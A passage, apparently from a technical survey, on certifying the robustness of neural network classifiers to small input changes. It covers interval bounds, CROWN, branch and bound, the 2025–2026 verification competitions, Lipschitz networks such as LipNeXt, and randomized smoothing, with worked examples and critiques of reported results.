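- For the clause above, let t = a + b + (1 − c). ReLU(1 − t) is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.
- For each variable x, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms, so it is 0 only if every variable is definitely true or false.

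The 3-SAT puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network's first output at least 1 and its second at most 0. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The theorem concerns the worst case, however, and three verifiers settled all 100 of Manino's networks, which had up to 100 variables.

### Interval bounds

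Interval bound propagation needs the least computation of any method for bounding the margin. It starts with a range for each input value, such as a colour value plus or minus 8/255, and computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time.

Suppose a layer computes z = Wa + b, and each entry of a lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The largest possible z takes the upper bound wherever the weight is positive and the lower bound wherever it is negative. The smallest takes the opposite choices. With c = (l + u)/2 for the centres of the ranges and r = (u − l)/2 for their half-widths, z lies within

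Wc + b ± |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). At the last layer, it is better to bound each difference F_y − F_j directly than to bound the two scores separately, because a change that raises both scores equally does no harm.

The interval calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, but the ranges can be far too wide. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each ReLU has an input between −1 and 1 and an output between 0 and 1, so the interval bound on the sum is 2, although reaching 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

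The error can prevent the verifier from certifying a robust prediction. If the true class has a constant score of 1.5 and its only rival has the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1], the margin is never below 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown". In a deep network, the excess width of each layer's intervals also feeds into the next layer.

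### The triangle relaxation and CROWN

A ReLU whose input range lies entirely on one side of zero is stable: it is always on or always off, so it acts as a linear function. The difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input range has l < 0 < u. On that range, the graph of a ReLU's output a against its input z is a bent line. The smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

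If a verifier replaces every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation, the problem becomes a linear programme. The triangle contains every input-output pair the ReLU can produce and some it can't, so the bound is sound but may be loose.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the top side of the triangle is (z + 1)/2. The first ReLU is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second, whose input is −x, is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and the result is 1, the true maximum. The lower bound on the margin rises from −0.5 to 0.5, the true minimum, which certifies the prediction. The linear bounds are tighter than the intervals here because they are written in terms of x, which both ReLUs share.

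Solving a linear programme for every rival class is slow on a large network. Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced a faster method, CROWN, in 2018. It bounds each unstable ReLU above by a single line, the top side of the triangle, and below by a single line, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the output to find a lower bound on F_y − F_j.

1. Write the difference as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
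2. Replace each ReLU with its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative.
3. Substitute the weighted sums that feed those ReLUs. The result depends on the outputs of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only a linear function of the input, g·x′ + c, remains.

The lowest value of that function over a norm ball of radius ε is g·x + c − ε‖g‖\*. The dual norm ‖g‖\* also gave the strength of the best first-order attack, but the linear function used there was an approximation near x, while this one is a proven bound on the whole ball. The verifier finds the ranges l and u for each hidden layer by running the same procedure from that layer.

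Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Researchers have also adapted such bounds to ranges of rotation angles and to training.

### Branch and bound

The triangle relaxation is not always exact. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x equals 0 for every x, but on the range from −1 to 1 the relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.5, because at x = 0 it allows the first ReLU to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0.

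Splitting the range at zero solves this. For x ≥ 0 the first ReLU is always on and the second always off, and for x ≤ 0 it is the other way round. All the ReLUs are then stable and the bound is exactly 0 on both halves.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, and if it is positive, the proof is done. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem in two, with the ReLU on in one part and off in the other. It bounds each part, discards those with a positive bound and splits the rest again. It also searches for a counterexample throughout and stops if it finds one. Splitting eventually fixes every ReLU as on or off, so the method is complete, but it may need up to 2^n subproblems for n unstable ReLUs. On networks with only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges instead can be more efficient.

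The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, does most of this on graphics processors. Its β-CROWN part builds the on and off conditions into the backward pass, so each split improves the bounds on the rest of the network without solving a separate linear programme.

### The 2025 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each test has a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and the teams run their tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or running out of time, and −150 for a wrong answer. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

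In 2025 α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points on the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. It settled 2,575 of 2,699 tests, or 95%, but that rate makes the tool look stronger than it is, because 1,080 of the tests involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The developers of α,β-CROWN also proposed four of the 16 main-track benchmarks.

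| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Tests settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Convolutional networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Convolutional network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

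Network size matters less than how many ReLUs the attacker can make unstable. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but in some of its tests the attacker may change only one pixel. The transformers are tiny and the radius is only 1/255, yet more than a third of their tests were still unresolved after 100 seconds each. The shares of tests solved include counterexamples as well as proofs, and the benchmark designers had removed many images that simpler methods could already settle, so these shares are not certified accuracies. No verifier comes close to handling the networks that lead the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which have hundreds of millions of parameters and are tested at a radius of 8/255.

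### Wrong answers from verifiers

A sound verification method can have an unsound implementation. One benchmark tests for this with 50 false properties, some of them with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. The tools NeuralSAT and CORA reported proofs for 12 and 18 of these properties, respectively. The benchmark's designers say such a report probably indicates a bug.

Both tools earned points for these "proofs", even though α,β-CROWN earned points for finding counterexamples to the same properties. Rounding partly explains this. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth.

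| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

Not all of these are bugs. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs by sampling, and its developer says its proofs are unsound. NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The counts also include claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

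The ranking on the CIFAR-100 benchmark depended heavily on the scoring rule. With no tolerance, NNV came first by reporting proofs for 190 of the 200 tests. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 tests. With the small tolerance, NNV lost points for exactly 19 proofs and fell to last place.

The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some errors may go unnoticed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter check for the following year's contest. A counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, it still earns points, but the organizers no longer use it to penalize another tool's proof.

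α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. If AI can write a competitive verifier that quickly, it becomes more important to check the answers independently of the code. Kaulen and colleagues name one long-term way to do so, which is to require every tool to output a proof that other software can check.

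### The Lipschitz certificate

Bound propagation analyses each input separately. The alternative is to limit how fast the scores can change anywhere. A score function F is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖2 ≤ L‖x′ − x‖2 for all x and x′.

Suppose the network predicts y with margin m, and an attacker changes the input by δ. To make a rival class j win, the attacker must reduce F_y − F_j by at least m. The cheapest way to do this is to lower F_y by m/2 and raise F_j by m/2, which moves the list of scores a distance of √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. The scores can move by at most L‖δ‖2, so the prediction cannot change if

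‖δ‖2 < m / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.8, the certified radius is 0.57. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one pass through the network and requires no search or extra software.

Finding a good value for L is hard. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is about a million. Even a margin of 10 would then give a certified radius of 0.000007, which is much smaller than the 0.004 change from moving one colour value by a single brightness step.

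The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant because the layers may stretch different directions. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

Overestimating a Lipschitz constant makes certificates smaller but never false. Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers had made some certificates unnecessarily small by taking the constant to be 1 for both softmax and the sigmoid, when the correct values are 1/2 and 1/4. An underestimate would be much worse, since it could certify predictions that an attacker can change.

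*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the computed bounds for standard networks vacuous and uses the margin to detect attacks instead. An attacker who changes the prediction with a small perturbation must end up near the decision boundary, where the margin is small, so a system that rejects small margins will catch the attack. This is guaranteed if L is valid, but the system also rejects every clean input whose margin is too small for a certificate. With estimated constants on a standard CIFAR-10 network, the paper's detectors rejected every attack tried, but the guarantee covered only 62–82% of them. At a radius of 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the network reduced that to 32.2%.

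### Networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers

Developers can avoid estimating L by building a network whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so their product is also 1. Orthogonal weight matrices do this and keep the signal from shrinking, because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A simpler method is to shrink each weight matrix until it cannot stretch any vector, but such a matrix still shrinks most directions, so after many layers the scores hardly respond to the input and the margins are tiny.

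These networks used to be small because keeping matrices orthogonal during training was slow. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them up in *LipNeXt*, using a design with four main parts.

- **Training by rotation.** An ordinary training step adds a correction to a matrix, which would spoil its orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. The exact rotation is an infinite series, but for small steps the first few terms are enough. Once per pass through the data, the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.
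- **Shifts instead of filters.** Convolutional networks use their filters to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter on a single channel preserves every length only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions. Without these shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.
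- **Absolute values instead of ReLUs.** A ReLU discards everything below zero. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest alone, which keeps the length of the vector the same.
- **Pooling by length.** Before the final classification, the network summarizes each channel by its ℓ2 norm, which cannot increase distances either.

The certificate assumes a constant of exactly 1. Computer arithmetic can only approximate that, so rounding matters here as well.

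### LipNeXt's results

The table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10. AOL and BRO are earlier ways of building 1-Lipschitz layers.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
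| BRO, with synthetic images (2025) | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, the larger LipNeXt does better on clean images but worse at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, which is also a problem in adversarial training. Synthetic images help here too. The 512-million-parameter version beats BRO by 5.5 points on clean images, but by only 1.3 points at the largest radius.

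Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. At a radius of 1, the smaller network reached 21.1% certified accuracy and the larger one 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters. At a radius of 36/255, they reached 40.3% and 41.2%. Hu and colleagues describe the result at 36/255 as a gain of three points over prior work, but their table also lists a BRO network at 40.7%. That network used synthetic images, unlike LipNeXt, but had only 86 million parameters.

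Larger networks reach higher certified accuracy, but the gains are small relative to the added size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider, and so about 16 times larger, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers also helped, but only up to 64.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Cost for each input | Tightness | Norms it suits |
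|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | About two passes | Usually very loose, unless training aimed at tight intervals | ℓ∞ |
| CROWN | Backward passes from every layer | Much tighter, but looser with depth and radius | Any, through the dual norm |
| Branch and bound | Seconds to minutes, and it may not finish | Exact if it finishes | Mainly ℓ∞ |
| 1-Lipschitz network | One pass | Tight only where the scores change as fast as the constant allows | ℓ2 |

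Converting a certificate from one norm to another is possible but wasteful. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r also covers ℓ∞ changes of up to r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the largest radius in the LipNeXt table covers changes of just under 2/255 to every colour value, while the pixel attacker may use 8/255. Covering every change that attacker can make would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, about four times the largest in the table. Randomized smoothing also suits ℓ2 and works with any classifier, but its certificates are probabilistic and need thousands of passes through the classifier for each image.

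### Why certificates cost accuracy

A verifier can rarely prove much about a network trained only for accuracy, so developers usually train for the certificate too. With interval bounds, they compute the lowest margin that the intervals allow and train the network to raise it. This penalizes looseness in the bounds as well as real weaknesses. In the example of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), training would treat a harmless function as if it could reach 2. Small weights and stable ReLUs can avoid the penalty, but a network whose ReLUs are all stable is linear on the perturbation ball. The vision transformers in the 2025 competition, which their developers kept small and trained for robustness to make them easier to verify, classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

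The constraint on a Lipschitz network applies everywhere, even where a fast change in the scores would do no harm. Training for a larger radius also requires larger margins. Two images from different classes cannot both have a certified radius r if they are less than 2r apart, so at least one of them must go without a certificate at that radius. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of clean ImageNet images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but only 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

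## Randomized smoothing

A Lipschitz network limits how fast its scores can change by restricting its weights. Randomized smoothing achieves something similar for any classifier, with no restrictions, by adding noise to the input and taking a vote. Given a base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that f most often assigns to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ξ) = c) is largest.

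The noise ξ consists of d independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The most likely class is A, with probability pA, and the second most likely is B, with probability pB.

If an attacker adds a small change δ to the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the vote stays the same whatever f does. A certificate uses that overlap to calculate a radius within which no change to the image can alter g's prediction. It applies to g and not to f, which may still be easy to fool.

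### The image as a database

The first guarantee of this kind came from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. A randomized algorithm V meets the standard if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. For databases u and u′ that differ in one record, and any set S of results,

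P(V(u) ∈ S) ≤ e^γ · P(V(u′) ∈ S) + τ.

Smaller values of γ and τ mean stronger privacy.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats the image as a database and its colour values as the records. It replaces the condition that two databases differ in one record with the condition that two images lie within a given distance of each other, measured by a norm. If a classifier is private in this sense, a small change in the image cannot greatly change its output.

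1. The system gives each class a score between 0 and 1 and averages it over the noise. The average s(x) equals the area under the curve P(score > t) as t runs from 0 to 1. The privacy inequality holds at every t, so it also holds for the area: s(x) ≤ e^γ · s(x + δ) + τ.
2. If the top class has average score sA before the attack, it therefore keeps at least (sA − τ)/e^γ. A rival with average score sB rises to at most e^γ·sB + τ.
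3. The prediction cannot change if the first number is larger than the second, which means that sA > e^(2γ)·sB + (1 + e^γ)·τ.

Anything computed from a differentially private result remains differentially private, so the noise can also go in after the network's first layer, and the rest of the network can have any design. Lecuyer and colleagues used this property to build the first certified defence for a large ImageNet network.

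The guarantee is valid but loose. With σ = 0.5 and average scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the standard differential privacy formula for Gaussian noise gives a radius of about 0.28. Calculating the exact overlap between the Gaussian distributions around the original and perturbed inputs gives a much larger radius.

### The worst base classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by asking which base classifier, among all those that choose A with probability pA around x, loses the most votes for A when the attacker moves the input to x + δ.

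Let t be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of δ, measured from x in units of σ. Around x, t has a standard normal distribution. Around x + δ, it has the same distribution shifted by ‖δ‖/σ. Moving the cloud therefore multiplies the probability density at each point by

exp(t‖δ‖/σ − ‖δ‖²/2σ²),

which depends only on t and rises with it. To make class A lose as many votes as possible, the worst classifier assigns A to the points with the lowest t, because those points lose the most probability. It keeps adding points until their total probability around x reaches pA. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

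The result is a half-space, all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. Class A then covers t ≤ Φ⁻¹(pA), and its probability after the attack is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The same argument in reverse gives B the points with the highest t, and its probability rises to at most

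Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ).

A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two inverse normal CDF values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 1.16, about four times the radius from the privacy argument. With the same σ, R falls to 0.64 for pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, and to 0.13 for pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.4.

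The noise is far larger than the attack. On an image with 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of 28, which is 24 times the certified radius. Almost all of this noise is perpendicular to the attack.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger one from pA, pB and σ alone. Both half-spaces can belong to the same classifier, and an attack slightly longer than R changes its vote. Later work established an exact link to Lipschitz networks by showing that the function Φ⁻¹(pA(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for every base classifier.

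### Certification by sampling

For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly, so the system has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for A. Reusing the first 100 would favour a class that had won partly by luck.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA, chosen so that the true pA is smaller with a probability of at most 0.1%.
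4. Abstain if the bound is 1/2 or less. Otherwise return A, with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound).

If A wins 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 1.145 instead of 1.163. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the radius drops to about 0.99.

The last step assumes the worst case for the runner-up, pB = 1 − pA. This is simple but sometimes too conservative. If pA is 0.45 and no other class has more than 0.05, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, but the procedure abstains.

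Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At 0.1% per image, certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

A finite sample limits the radius even if f never makes a mistake. If all n votes go to A, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 that is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Certified accuracy therefore drops abruptly to zero at a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes 24 million.

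Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer votes. With 100 votes, Cohen and colleagues' system classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%. The certificate rules out a wrong answer, but an attacker can still make the system abstain most of the time with a change slightly shorter than R, which can leave class A only just ahead of class B.

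### The shape of the noise

Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because its density depends only on ℓ2 length. Other norms need other shapes, and noise spread evenly over a cube is a simple example. Suppose each noise value is equally likely to be anywhere between −b and b. The noisy copies then fill a cube of width 2b around the image. If the attacker moves the image by δ1 along one axis, the old and new cubes differ by a slab containing |δ1|/2b of the volume. Moves along several axes lose at most the sum of the slabs, ‖δ‖1/2b. No class can lose more of the vote than that, so A keeps its majority if

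‖δ‖1 < 2b(pA − 1/2).

The cube therefore gives an ℓ1 certificate. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best noise shape for each norm, under a formal definition of "best", matches a shape from the physics of crystals. This shape is a cube for ℓ1 and a sphere for ℓ2. Compared with the best earlier method on ImageNet, uniform noise raised certified accuracy from 40% to 49% at an ℓ1 radius of 1, and from 14% to 25% at a radius of 4.

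Randomized smoothing can also use non-numerical noise, such as random changes to the words in a text. In one text classifier, this certifies 84.7% of news articles against one edit and 14.5% against five. Researchers have also randomized rotation angles and training data.

### The problem with ℓ∞ in high dimension

Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of input values, converts it to an ℓ∞ radius. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 therefore covers changes of about 5.4/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, where the usual budget is 8/255. On a standard ImageNet input of 150,528 values, it covers only 0.8/255, and the usual budget is 4/255. Covering the ImageNet budget would take an ℓ2 radius of 6.09, more than three times the largest that can be certified with 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5.

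One might hope to find a noise distribution better suited to ℓ∞. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that a large family of distributions cannot help much. Their theorem covers noise whose values are independent and follow the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. If pA is at least 1/2, the largest ℓ∞ radius that anyone can certify from pA and pB is at most

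(σ / 2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d values and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the sum by εd, because these changes don't cancel, so an ε of around σ/√d is enough to change the vote. The same effect let 10,000 tiny changes defeat a linear classifier.

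With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the upper bound on the certified ℓ∞ radius is 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise achieves a third of that, so the theorem leaves room for at most a threefold improvement. At these settings, the bound does not rule out the usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but it does rule out 4/255 on ImageNet. Uniform noise in a cube works well for ℓ1 but is much worse for ℓ∞. Whatever the probabilities, it cannot certify a radius above 2b/d, where b is half the cube's side length and d is the input dimension. For the same σ, this limit is 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10.

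Yang and colleagues extend the limit to every noise distribution, even one that varies with the input. They show that, for large d, smoothing cannot achieve useful certified accuracy against ℓ∞ perturbations much larger than order 1/√d.

Both results assume that the certificate uses only the class probabilities under noise. They are also easy to overinterpret, because the noise a task can tolerate may grow with d. For example, a classifier that only has to tell an all-black image from an all-white one can tolerate a σ proportional to √d, so its certified ℓ∞ radius doesn't shrink as d grows.

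Higher resolution has a milder version of this effect. Cohen and colleagues point out that a 224 × 224 image stays recognizable under more noise than a 56 × 56 one. Averaging each 4 × 4 block turns the large image into the small one and divides the noise by four, so the large image can take four times the σ. This offsets the fourfold increase in √d, so extra pixels of the same scene need not reduce the ℓ∞ radius, but they don't increase it either. If the task depends on fine detail, the extra noise destroys that detail.

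### Using more than the class probabilities

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. The standard certificate must hold for every base classifier with the observed pA, including the half-space classifier, and it ignores the curvature of the real decision boundary. In one example they construct, with noise uniform over a ball, the base classifier still assigns the right class to nearly every noisy copy after the attack, but the certificate's lower bound on the probability of the right class falls to zero as the dimension d grows.

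One proposed method tests the base classifier f with several noise distributions during certification but still uses only one for prediction, so accuracy on clean images stays the same. Fewer possible base classifiers fit all the measurements, which improves the worst case that the certificate must cover. With enough distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the true robustness of the smoothed classifier g.

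The difficulty is that the number of distributions grows exponentially with d, because the general proof divides the input space into a grid and measures f on each cell. Even two cells per colour value would mean 2^3072 cells for a CIFAR-10 image, or about 10^925. Knowing something about the shape of the boundary in advance could reduce this number a lot, but nobody knows that shape for a large network. Other researchers have also enlarged the radius by adding information about how the vote changes near x, but Ettedgui and colleagues note that even first derivatives take an enormous amount of computation.

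Some evidence suggests that the standard certificate could be improved for real classifiers. For nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images that the test models classified correctly, slightly wider noise made the predicted class more likely, which cannot happen where the standard certificate is the best possible. The test doesn't show how much larger the certified radius could be, so for now it is a reason for further research but doesn't provide a practical way around the limits.

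### Certified accuracy and cost

The base classifier must classify noisy images correctly, so developers usually train it on them. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on noisy ImageNet images.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

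More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Each certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics processor, so certifying all 50,000 validation images would have taken about two months. The team tested 500, so the 49% figure has a standard error of about two percentage points.

A newer design puts a diffusion model in front of the classifier to remove the noise, so the classifier needs no special training. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested such a system with a large vision transformer, σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples per image. It reached 51.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 48.2% at 0.75. A smoothed ResNet-50 with 2,000 samples reached 47.6% and 41.1% at the same radii.

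On ImageNet, randomized smoothing certifies many more images than Lipschitz networks do. At radius 1, the smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 certifies 37% of images, while the much larger LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4%. But LipNeXt needs one pass per image instead of 100,000, and its certificates have no sampling error. The two approaches are much closer on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble of smoothed networks certifies 48.4% of images at radius 0.5 and the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at radius 0.42.

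*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines smoothing with random components inside a Lipschitz network and reports higher certified accuracy than several rivals, but its table is a poor basis for ranking the methods. The table lists standard smoothing at 0% on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, where Cohen and colleagues certified 49%. It also lists nonzero accuracy for several methods at σ = 0.25 and radius 1.5, which is six times σ. An ordinary Gaussian vote would need about seven billion unanimous samples to certify that radius, though some of the methods may use other certificates.

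### Faster certificates

Stopping the sampling once the result is clear saves time without weakening the guarantee, provided the confidence bound stays valid whenever the sampling stops. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed one such method, published in 2024, at 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Standard smoothing took 9.8 seconds and had almost the same certified accuracy.

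Lin and colleagues' method avoids the noisy passes almost entirely. It approximates the network's internal features near x by a linear function, which gives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores under noise. It then converts this Gaussian into a simpler distribution over class probabilities, draws 100,000 samples from it and computes a confidence bound as usual. Certification takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it takes 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the method is up to 494 times faster than standard smoothing.

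Lin and colleagues describe the guarantee as formal, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximation, not the difference between the approximation and the real network. An accompanying theorem bounds part of this difference when the scores vary little, but it does not bound the error of the linear step. The radius accounts for neither error.

The reported results suggest that the difference is large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, direct sampling at σ = 0.5 certifies 8.4% of images at radius 0 and 0.8% at radius 0.5. For a network trained the same way, the reported figures for the new method are 85.4% and 81.1%. Direct sampling with 100,000 samples estimates pA very accurately, so the smoothed network must misclassify most of the images, and no valid method could certify 81.1% of the images as correct. The higher figures describe the approximation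 and should not count as the network's certified accuracy.

### Votes among selected samples

Some systems discard noisy copies that look implausible or that f classifies with low confidence, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting these vote shares into the usual formula can produce false certificates. If a filter discards nine copies in ten and A wins 90% of the rest, A's share is 0.9, but the probability that a random copy passes the filter and gets class A is only 0.09. The Neyman–Pearson argument applies to this probability, not to the share, which also depends on how many copies pass the filter. That number can change when the attacker moves the input.

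They give an example with a single input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps copies below −1, which f assigns to class 0, and copies above 1, which f assigns to class 1. At x = −0.1, class 0 receives 57.6% of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, the vote changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away.

The safe correction is to divide by all the samples, including the discarded ones. The two probabilities are then 0.184 and 0.136, and the formula gives (1/2)·(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The correction leaves the predictions unchanged and needs no extra passes, but it often gives a smaller radius than the system could support.

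The usual formula stays valid if the set of retained inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It is therefore safe to keep only images whose values lie between 0 and 1. The set retained by a confidence filter is usually not convex. Khilji and colleagues prove that, for filters in general, the vote shares among retained copies guarantee no positive radius. They also found label changes inside the supposedly certified radii for a confidence filter that other researchers had released. For some nonconvex filters, a proven limit on the spread of the retained copies gives a valid radius that can be larger than the safe correction allows.

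### Certificates that hold on average

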